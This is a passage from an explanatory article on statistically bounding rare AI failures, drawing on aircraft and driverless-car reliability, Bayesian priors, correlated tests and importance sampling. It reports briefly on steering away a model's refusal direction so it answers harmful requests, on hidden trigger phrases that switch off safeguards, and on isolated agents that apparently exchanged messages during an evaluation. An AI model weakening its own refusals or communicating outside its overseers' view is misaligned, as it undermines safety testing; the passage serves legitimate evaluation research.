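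Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary, but the choices behind it are more debatable, including which two failure rates to compare. With 520 prompts and no failures, comparing one in 1,000 with one in 2,000 makes the test look nearly worthless. Comparing one in 100 with one in 1,000 makes it look excellent, since the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 110. A developer who reports only a likelihood ratio can therefore choose a flattering comparison. The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57% in both cases, because calculating it doesn't require a pair of rates.

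### Is 100,000 trials really the limit?

The most consequential claim in Kaur's preprint is that a boundary exists below which no feasible test of this kind is informative. If testers can afford at most N<sub>max</sub> independent trials, the lowest rate for which a clean test can achieve the required factor is

p<sub>min</sub> ≈ ln(F) / [N<sub>max</sub>(1 − r)]

The boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000 with 100,000 trials, a factor of two and a comparison between a rate and half that rate. For harms that may be rarer than that, Kaur advises the field to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The result applies to fixed sets of prompts. Kaur uses different failure probabilities for attackers who adapt to the system's answers.

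A run of 100,000 trials with no failures would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate. That is useful if the worry is a rate of 1 in 1,000, but the run could not distinguish well between a rate of 1.4 in 100,000 and half that rate.

Kaur assumes the ceiling of 100,000 without arguing that larger tests would cost too much. Researchers have run larger tests for decades. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Angell and colleagues' repeated sampling produced more than three million answers. Those answers give precise rates for the 313 requests and much less information about others, but they show that generating millions of outputs is practical.

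The boundary is inversely proportional to the number of trials. With a million independent trials it would be 1.4 in a million, and with a billion, 1.4 in a billion. At a cent to generate and judge each answer, a million trials would cost $10,000 and a billion would cost $10 million. Kaur's ceiling therefore looks too low by at least a factor of ten for short answers that a program can judge. It is far too high if physicians have to read every answer, or if each trial is an agent run that takes hours.

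Automated judges make mistakes that start to matter in very large tests. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms in a million trials, which people could still check by hand. Missed failures are a bigger problem, because if the judge overlooks half of them, the true failure rate could be twice the calculated bound, and running more trials would not reveal this.

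Even a billion trials may be too few for some purposes, but they would be enough for the earlier example of health messages, where δ is eight in a billion. To support that bound with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 375 million trials without a failure, or three days' worth of those messages. Users would produce that many soon after release, but somebody would have to judge the answers.

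### Aircraft software and the limits of testing

Software engineers reached a similar conclusion about aircraft in the early 1990s. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure of a system in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) did not consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

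The trial here is an hour of operation, and by the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the software. After t<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, that observer should give the software a chance of

t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

of running for another t hours without one. The chance that it will last as long again is therefore 50%. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance that it will survive a further million is only about 0.1%. For even odds of surviving a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion, which is about 114,000 years. Strong and well-founded prior beliefs could shorten the test, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that engineers could usually justify them for complex software.

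Butler and Finelli of NASA estimated how long engineers would have to test a system to see one failure. If the system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is ten billion hours. Engineers would wait more than a million years on average if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

Butler and Finelli also considered running the tests faster than real time. Flight-control software takes in about ten inputs a second, so its tests can hardly run faster than a flight. Software that receives one input an hour, and needs a tenth of a second to process it, could get through the same test in about 32 years. With one input a month, the test would take 16 days. They considered such systems unusual, and added that checking whether each output is correct often takes longer than producing it. That checking problem applies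 to chatbots too, although their developers can produce test outputs faster than an aircraft engineer can, because thousands of copies can answer prompts at once.

Testing and repairing software for longer makes it more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system. After 40 failures and repairs, engineers had tested the system for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. After 130, the estimated mean was nearly four times as long, but total testing time had reached 70 times that new mean. The common faults appear early, and each remaining one takes longer to find and contributes less to the failure rate.

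Another proposed way around the limit was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions fail independently, each on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Engineers could measure each version's failure rate and calculate the rate of joint failures. However, in Knight and Leveson's experiment the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. Without independence, engineers have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which again takes too long.

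According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for validating its most demanding class of software. But the standard also acknowledges that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### How many miles would a driverless car need?

Driverless cars are the best-known application of the argument. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

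Kalra and Paddock did the same for more ambitious claims and more common events. All their figures are in miles, at 95% confidence. The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists.

| Claim | Deaths (humans: 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (humans: 77) | Reported crashes (humans: 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most the human rate, with no events in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
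| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Testers would have to observe about 100 deaths before they could make either claim in the lower two rows. The first row's figure of 275 million miles is optimistic because it applies only if there are no deaths. It rises to about 435 million miles after one death and about 578 million after two.

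Later critics disputed details of the calculation without changing its scale. The blog Driverless Future objected that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. With the blog's figures, the requirement would be about 290 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised several such estimates for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact zero-failure formula, and it matters little for the 11 billion figure, where the expected number of deaths is about 99. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complained that Kalra and Paddock had cited neither of the 1993 papers.

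The evidence has grown since the calculation appeared. By 2015, Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles without a death. That record supports an upper bound of 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a total of more than 20 million miles for Waymo, the successor to Google's project. Even without a death, 20 million miles would support only a bound of 15 per 100 million, about 14 times the human rate. With 100 million miles and no deaths, the bound would be 3 per 100 million, still nearly three times the human rate.

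Claims about injuries need far less driving. Human drivers would cause about 15 reported injuries in 20 million miles, so a fleet with eight or fewer over that distance could claim a lower rate with 95% confidence. This assumes that the fleet drove on comparable roads, that its software did not change, and that injury records are equally complete for the fleet and human drivers. Kalra and Paddock point out that people don't report all injuries, and that the true human rate may be nearer 103 per 100 million miles than the reported 77. In early testing, a trained driver almost always sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, so a clean record was partly due to that driver.

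The human rate also changes over time. On American roads it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09, and safer vehicles account for much of the fall. Developers may aim far lower. Zhao and colleagues mention one death in ten billion miles as a likely target, and by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive about 30 billion miles without a death to support it. Koopman (2025) adds in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the overall rate would not settle whether the public should accept the cars. They might kill fewer people in total while shifting the danger onto a particular group, or drive in ways that people would call negligent in a human.

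## How do prior knowledge and dependent tests change the bound?

The figure of 275 million miles does not account for what engineers knew about a driverless car before its first test drive, and it assumes that each mile is an independent trial. Prior knowledge can make the required test much shorter, while dependence between trials usually makes a test weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials.

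### Starting from a partial belief

A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior that assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Few engineers have beliefs that detailed, so engineers often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead. In their paper on driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues object that such a curve adds assumptions nobody has justified. When a test has few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

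Bishop, Littlewood and others introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 to deal with this problem, and Strigini, Zhao and Salako have since helped extend it. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

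Suppose the trial is a prompt, the target is a failure rate of at most one in 1,000, and the assessor holds the 90% belief above. The worst prior follows in two steps:

- A clean test favours the lowest failure rates most, so the worst case gives the system no credit for being better than promised. It puts the whole 90% at exactly one in 100,000.
- The remaining 10% could lie anywhere above that. The worst place is just above one in 1,000, where the system misses the target but has the best chance of passing the test anyway.

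After n independent prompts without a failure, the probability that the system meets the target is then at least

0.9(1 − 0.00001)<sup>n</sup> / [0.9(1 − 0.00001)<sup>n</sup> + 0.1(1 − 0.001)<sup>n</sup>]

The assessor starts at odds of 9 to 1, and 95% corresponds to 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 755 clean prompts, whereas the classical bound needs 2,995. For a prior confidence θ in a strict rate ε, a target b and a desired final confidence c, the number is approximately

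n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (b − ε)

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean prompts needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,191 |
| 50% | 2,973 |
| 80% | 1,574 |
| 90% | 755 |
| 95% | 0 |

As the last row shows, prior confidence reduces the amount of testing needed. An assessor who is already 95% confident needs no tests, and one who starts at 90% needs only enough evidence to reach 95%.

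The classical 95% guarantee holds whatever anyone believed beforehand, while the Bayesian 95% probability that this particular system meets the target is only as reliable as the prior. A system that fails slightly more than once in 1,000 prompts would pass the 755-prompt Bayesian test 47% of the time, compared with 5% for the 2,995-prompt classical test. The assessor accepts the 47% risk only because they believe such systems are rare.

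Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to support the claim. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million, compared with 275 million under the classical method. Neither could use a record without deaths to claim that the cars are more than 100 times safer, because the stated belief does not support any lower rate.

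Deaths during the test remove the advantage. After 43 deaths, the 90% assessor would need about 79 billion miles to claim a rate 20% below the human one, compared with 6.4 billion under a standard flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely.

### The worst prior depends on the question

No prior is cautious for every purpose. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for confidence in a bound differs from the worst prior for the expected failure rate. An assessor who uses either prior for the other purpose gets a result that is too optimistic.

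A buyer may instead want to know the chance that the software will get through its next 46 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for any number of observed failures, still assuming that demands are independent. With a flat prior, 4,602 failure-free demands would make the chance of 46 more successes about 99%. They then keep only three facts about the flat prior: the probability it gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The worst prior that fits those facts requires 46,861 failure-free demands for the same 99%. The tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the flat prior that an assessor might never have meant to assert.

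With some partial priors, an assessor who sees a single failure can never reach the goal, however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad think this shows that the assessor's evidence was too weak to rule out a bad system, rather than that the method is too cautious.

Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that, after a repair, it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume the repair achieved nothing than to restart the count. Under that approach, with the flat prior, software that has failed once needs 9,229 demands in total. If the failure came at the 100th demand, a team that restarted the count would finish after 4,702.

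### What could justify the prior for a neural network?

Zhao and colleagues look mainly to the parts of a system that are not neural networks. A driverless car, for example, can have a simple monitor that stops it safely when something goes wrong. Engineers can verify a small conventional program like this much more thoroughly than the network that does the driving. They could base the 90% on how many similar programs that passed the same checks later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Clean runs in a simulator could raise the figure.

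An agent that handles files could have a comparable safeguard, such as a fixed rule that blocks deletions outside one folder. A medical chatbot is harder to protect this way because no simple program recognises dangerous advice. The monitor would probably be another language model. Its failure rate would be uncertain, and it might fail on the same cases as the chatbot.

Compiling a record that shows nine in ten comparable neural networks fail at most once in 100,000 prompts would require measuring each network's failure rate that precisely. By the rule of three, that takes about 300,000 prompts without a failure per network, whereas the prior was meant to reduce the number needed to 755.

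Without such a record, the 90% is an expert's opinion, and experts can be badly wrong about new technology. One early forecast of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle crew was about 800 times too low. Suppose only half of the systems that experts give a 90% chance of achieving the strict rate actually achieve it. The starting probability is then 50%, and under the same worst case, 755 clean prompts raise it to 68% instead of 95%.

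Developers might prefer to rely on the record of an earlier version. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for the 90% assessor, before the company updates the car's software. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse can accept it without further driving. One who is 99% certain needs about 19 million clean miles from the new version, and one who is 80% certain needs about 170 million.

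The last figure is more than twice what the assessor would have required of the original car, because the 90% belief was about the old version and only an 80% belief in a comparison between the two versions carries over. In the worst prior, the other 20% represents an excellent old version and an unacceptable new one, which more clean miles with the old car cannot rule out. For neural networks, 80% may not be too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues warn that an individual update can reduce reliability even when the overall trend is improving, especially in systems that depend heavily on machine learning.

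### Prompts that fail together

These prompt counts are correct only if the trials are independent. Test authors often write a few templates and produce many variants of each, so a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. The 520 prompts in such a test provide less information than 520 unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

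where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how similar the results within a family are. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if every prompt in a family gets the same result. Kaur gives the example of families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, and 520 prompts are worth about 153.

It is tempting to put 153 into the zero-failure formula, which would raise the upper bound from 0.57% to 1.9%. Kaur advises against this. The design effect describes how much clustering increases the variance of an observed rate, and it doesn't give the exact probability of a clean test. That probability depends on how failures cluster as well as on how strongly, as the following bounds for 520 clean prompts in families of 25 show:

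| Assumption | ρ | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts are independent | 0 | 0.57% |
| In one family in ten all prompts get the same result, and the rest are independent | 0.1 | 0.64% |
| Failure rates vary smoothly between families (the beta-binomial model) | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| The test counts as 153 independent prompts | 0.1 | 1.9% |
| All prompts in every family get the same result | 1 | 13% |

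Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model or another method that represents the dependence directly. Under both that model and the design effect, clustering makes a clean result more likely for a given failure rate, and therefore weaker as evidence. But testers need a value for ρ, which they can't estimate from a clean test because every result is the same. They have to take it from earlier tests that produced failures, or assume a pessimistic value.

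The Claude 2 model card from 2023 shows how an unclear trial unit hides this problem. It reports 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five sampled responses per prompt. Kaur points out that, according to the card, about half of the responses were affected in one of the four cases, which describes correlation within a cluster without quantifying it. If a prompt counted as harmful whenever at least one of its responses was, the four prompts could have produced between 5 and 18 harmful responses, an observed rate of 0.3% to 1.1% per response. Treating the 1,640 responses as independent would also have made the evidence look stronger than it was. Kaur suggests that developers report the trial unit together with either ρ or the effective number of trials, and finds that hardly any do.

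Adaptive testing makes the unit even larger. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the previous answer, Kaur counts all 100 as one trial. A second trial would need another operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

Runs can also become dependent during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during an evaluation, so their runs were not independent trials.

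### When a clean record stops being reassuring

The design effect requires a value for the correlation, but an assessor may believe only that the trials are probably independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) work out how this doubt affects the result.

They use a model with two unknowns: the failure rate p and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. If λ equals p, the trials are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. The probability of n trials without a failure is

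(1 − p)[1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]<sup>n−1</sup>

When λ is 1, every later test has the same result as the first, and the expression reduces to 1 − p. A system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 then has a 99.9% chance of passing every test, however many are run.

Salako and Zhao use the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Assessors used that target for part of the protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in the United Kingdom. Salako and Zhao imagine three assessors who are between 60% and 83% confident, before any testing, that the system meets the target. If the assessors assume the tests are independent, their confidence rises steadily towards 100% as the system completes more tests without failure.

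Each assessor then allows a 5% chance that results are positively dependent and a 5% chance that they are negatively dependent, so that failures and successes tend to alternate. Under the worst prior that fits these beliefs, confidence at first stays close to the earlier curve, then peaks and falls towards zero, even though the system has never failed. Allowing for positive dependence causes this fall, and allowing for negative dependence makes no visible difference.

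The same thing happens in the earlier example with 90% prior confidence. The table gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, for different prior probabilities of positive dependence:

| Clean prompts | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 755 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 92.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| 100,000 | practically 100% | 97.1% | 86.9% |
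| 1 million | practically 100% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

With 5% doubt about the test, no number of clean prompts is enough for 95% confidence. Confidence collapses in the last row because even a system that fails once in 100,000 prompts would be expected to fail about ten times in a million. Its chance of not failing at all is one in 22,000. After a million clean prompts, the only explanation in the worst prior that fits the record well is that the system is unacceptable and the test fails to expose it.

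Ordinary flaws in a test have the same effect as total dependence between prompts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several. The inputs may all be easy, the program that generates them may never produce the kind that causes failures, or the judge may overlook failures. A 5% chance that at least one of these flaws is present would be a modest estimate for a new set of chatbot prompts with an automated judge.

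Very small doubts about whether tests are independent can matter when the required confidence is high. In one of Salako and Zhao's calculations, a system completes 100,000 tests without failing. If the assessor assumes the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor instead gives positive dependence a prior probability of 0.35%, the bound rises to one in ten, about 2,000 times as high.

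Their results are less severe for software that might have no faults at all. If an assessor of a simple protection system gives a 70% probability to it being faultless and 5% to positive dependence between tests, confidence in the target never falls as clean tests accumulate, but levels off at about 93%. Further tests can't raise it beyond that because a faultless system and a useless test would both produce an endless clean record. A 70% probability of being faultless would not be credible for a large language model.

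A few early failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than a perfect record would, because a test that has recorded both failures and successes can't be one that always gives the same result. A long run of successes after that counts in the system's favour again, though the assessor may need very many. Testers who have seen no failures can get some of the same reassurance by planting known bad answers among the outputs and checking that the judge catches them. This rules out a judge that can't recognise bad answers, but the prompts could still be too easy.

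The model is crude. It links each result only to the one before and keeps the strength of the link constant, so it can't represent families of prompts scattered through a test or a system that changes over time. The worst prior is also deliberately extreme. Salako and Zhao therefore suggest using the method to check how sensitive a claim is to the independence assumption. In the table, a 1% doubt about independence lowers confidence by only half a percentage point after 755 clean prompts, so the assumption hardly matters, but after a million prompts nearly all of the stated confidence depends on it.

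## How can failures too rare to show up in a test be measured?

A plain test can only measure failures that turn up in it. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below one in 100 million takes about 300 million independent trials without a failure. A test of a few thousand prompts would almost certainly produce no failures, whether the true rate was one in 100 million or one in a million. Physicists and chemists have the same problem with rare events in simulations. They change the sampling so that the event happens often, then calculate how often it would have happened without the change.

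### Making failures common, then correcting for it

The most widely used method of this kind is importance sampling. Let P(x) be the probability that the model produces output x, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as a failure and 0 if not. The failure rate is

p = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x) h(x)

Testers then choose a second distribution, Q, called the proposal, in which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

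p = Σ<sub>x</sub> Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · h(x)

Testers draw n outputs from the proposal Q and count each failure as its weight, P(x) / Q(x), instead of as 1. For example, a failure that Q makes 2,000 times as likely counts as 1/2,000. The estimate is the sum of the failures' weights divided by n. If Q can produce every failure that P can, the method is unbiased, which means that its estimates average out to p over many repeated tests.

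Suppose that p is 0.0001 and the testers can afford 1,000 samples. A plain test would have no failures about 90% of the time. Its relative error, the typical chance error as a share of the true rate, is

√[(1 − p) / (np)] = √(0.9999 / 0.1) ≈ 316%

With a proposal that fails 20% of the time, the same 1,000 samples contain about 200 failures. If they all have the same weight, it is 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, and the relative error falls to

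√[(1 − 0.2) / (0.2 × 1,000)] ≈ 6%

Plain sampling would need about 2.5 million samples to do as well.

An ideal proposal distribution would produce only failures, each in proportion to its original probability. Every weight would then equal the failure probability p, so a single sample would give the exact answer. Constructing that distribution requires already knowing p, so testers have to approximate it.

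### How an estimate can be too low without warning

Weights are rarely equal in practice. Suppose two kinds of failure each have a probability of 0.00005. The proposal produces the first kind in 20% of outputs and the second in only 1 of every 100,000. A failure of the first kind then has a weight of 0.00025, and one of the second kind has a weight of 5.

In 99 out of 100 tests with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears. The testers then estimate a rate of about 0.00005, half the true rate, and calculate an error of only 6% from their 200 equal weights. In the remaining test, one failure of the second kind raises the estimate to about 0.005, some 50 times the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but a team that runs only one test won't get an estimate close to it.

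If the proposal never produces the second kind of failure, the estimate is about 0.00005 every time. Taking more samples makes the estimate look more precise but doesn't correct it.

Building a proposal brings back part of the problem with scenario lists, because testers need some idea of what they are looking for. For example, weakening a chatbot's tendency to refuse will produce more answers to harmful requests, but it may not produce more wrong doses in answers to harmless questions. A tester who had not thought of wrong doses would see no sign that the test was missing them.

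### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It needs a score, s, that rises as an output gets closer to failure. Testers set increasing levels L<sub>1</sub>, L<sub>2</sub>, …, L<sub>K</sub>, where reaching the last one is the failure itself. The failure rate is then a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(s ≥ L<sub>1</sub>) × P(s ≥ L<sub>2</sub> | s ≥ L<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(s ≥ L<sub>K</sub> | s ≥ L<sub>K−1</sub>)

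In the adaptive version, testers draw 1,000 samples and set the first level at the score that the top 100 reach. They discard the other 900 and copy the remaining 100 until there are 1,000 again. They then alter the copies at random, rejecting any change that puts a copy below the level, and set the next level in the same way. If failure is the sixth level and the probability of reaching each level from the one before is 0.1, the failure rate is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million.

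If the samples at every level were independent, those 6,000 would give a relative error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million samples to reach the same error. The real error is larger because copies of the same survivor resemble each other.

Splitting works best when failures develop gradually. Dorman and colleagues note that if the property of interest is almost always zero, testers need a smoother substitute that correlates with it. For example, an insult may build up over several sentences, but a medical answer that is correct except for one fatal dose has no obvious intermediate stage.

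Weighted ensemble sampling shifts computation toward suspicious answers while the model is still writing them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method from molecular simulation. Suppose that 1,000 partly written answers each have a weight of 0.001. At a checkpoint, ten of them look as if they could turn harmful and the other 990 do not. The program randomly resamples each group to 500 members, keeping the group's total weight the same. Each of the 500 suspicious answers now has a weight of 0.01 / 500 = 0.00002, and each of the others has 0.99 / 500 = 0.00198. The model continues writing all 1,000 until the next checkpoint, where the program groups them again. The final estimate of the failure rate is the total weight of the answers that the judge counts as failures.

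The original model writes every word, so the method has no proposal distribution that could rule out a kind of failure. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups. But bad grouping makes the estimate noisier, and a very noisy estimate of a rare event is usually too low.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A low average failure rate can come from rare inputs or from rare outputs, and researchers have mostly studied the two separately. In work on rare inputs, the prompt is random and the model always chooses its most probable next token, so a given prompt either always causes a failure or never does. For example, a chatbot might fail only when the prompt contains a hidden phrase that switches off its safeguards. In work on rare outputs, the prompt is fixed and the model's answer is random, so researchers study the elicitation probability, which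 is the chance that the prompt produces a failure.

An AI system's failure rate in use depends on both rare inputs that trigger failures and rare bad answers to common inputs, and a method for measuring one can miss the other entirely. Sampling a million answers to ordinary questions won't detect a failure triggered by a hidden phrase if none of the questions contain it. If a common question gets a bad answer once in 100,000 times, a test that samples one answer to each of a million different prompts will rarely detect the problem.

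### Tests on small models with known answers

Research on rare inputs to language models began with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), a paper from the Alignment Research Center. Wu and Hilton studied three very small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were short random strings of eight types, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and English words, with each token drawn independently. They counted it as a failure when the model rated one particular token as the most likely to come next, a harmless stand-in for a real failure.

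This simple setting let them measure the true probabilities by brute force. For each model and type of input, they ran the model on 2<sup>32</sup> random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model. With so few runs, plain sampling would usually miss even the most common of these tokens.

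Two of the methods used importance sampling. The first adjusted each position in the input separately, favouring tokens that raised the target token's score. The second changed one token at a time in a long random walk, so it could take advantage of combinations of tokens. The first method worked better on the smaller models, and the second worked better on the larger ones.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which works from the internal numbers a model computes on the way to its output (its activations) rather than searching for a failing input. The simpler version recorded how far the target token's score fell below the highest-scoring token's on ordinary inputs, fitted a curve based on the bell curve to those gaps, and calculated how often the gap should close. Its estimates were barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

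The more elaborate version splits each recorded set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and calculates how many of these artificial combinations would produce the target token. A sample of n inputs gives n<sup>2</sup> combinations, so 65,536 inputs could stand in for about 4.3 billion. The estimate assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

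Importance sampling gave the best estimates in Wu and Hilton's tests, followed by the method of recombined activations. They still consider extrapolation promising because importance sampling has to find at least one input that fails. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is infeasible, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only on a cue nobody can guess would pose a similar problem.

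One weakness of the ranking is that it compares estimates adjusted using the true probabilities, which someone testing a real system would not have. Wu and Hilton made the adjustment because importance sampling often returned an estimate of exactly zero, which the scoring formula could not handle. They adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of all tokens except the one being scored.

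### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

Angell and colleagues studied rare outputs in chatbots that people use. The jump from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, mentioned earlier, comes from their comparison of five models. The 313 harmful requests came from the StrongREJECT benchmark and contained no trick wording.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one most-probable answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
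|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

Part of the increase could come from the judge, a small language model. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. Based on the figure for Olmo, this judge seems to be more accurate than that. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's harmless answers. Its error rate might not be the same for models that word their refusals differently.

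Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to avoid drawing 10,000 samples for every request. Their proposal distribution was an unsafe version of the same model, made by activation steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They found a direction associated with refusing by comparing the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. Partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less often.

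The weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models can produce very large differences between weights. For example, if the proposal makes each of 200 tokens only 5% more likely, the weight of the whole answer shrinks to about 1/17,000. Angell and colleagues limited this effect by steering weakly, blending the unsafe model's token probabilities with the original's, and switching back to the original model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings automatically, using a tenth of the requests.

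The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for invented facts and for flattery of the user, which Angell and colleagues measured on 20 prompts each. The saving in samples is far smaller than the factor of 2,500 in the worked example, where every failure had the same weight.

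The brute-force reference can't confirm the lowest estimates, because it had only 10,000 samples per request. A rate of one in 1,000 gives about ten failures, and the 95% interval then runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also left out every request for which brute force found no failures, about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B. This biases the remaining reference values upward near the limit of what brute force can detect. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 samples, and any failure makes its reference value at least ten times too high.

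For one request about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimated failure rate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion. Confirming that by plain sampling would take about 200 billion answers, on average, for each failure found. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was zero for the same request but 14% for one rewording. An estimate of zero from importance sampling means that the judge flagged none of the sampled answers, so the true rate could still be above zero, as it could after a test with no failures.

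### Scoring an estimate that may be zero

Comparing these methods requires a rule for scoring their errors. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of one in 1,000 and an estimate of zero are both within 0.001 of it, so the ordinary difference is useless. Wu and Hilton used a formula called the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true rate p and the estimate e:

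p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

It is zero for a perfect estimate and infinite for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced it with a family of scoring rules in which users decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate:

∫<sub>p</sub><sup>e</sup> (t − p)(t + ε)<sup>−α</sup> dt

The formula adds up a penalty for every value t between the true rate and the estimate. A larger α makes the penalty steeper near zero, so underestimates cost more. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu then multiply by p<sup>α−2</sup> so that the same relative error costs about the same at any level of rarity. Ignoring ε, the penalties are:

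| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

The rule is also proper, meaning that the best strategy is to report one's honest estimate rather than inflate it to be safe.

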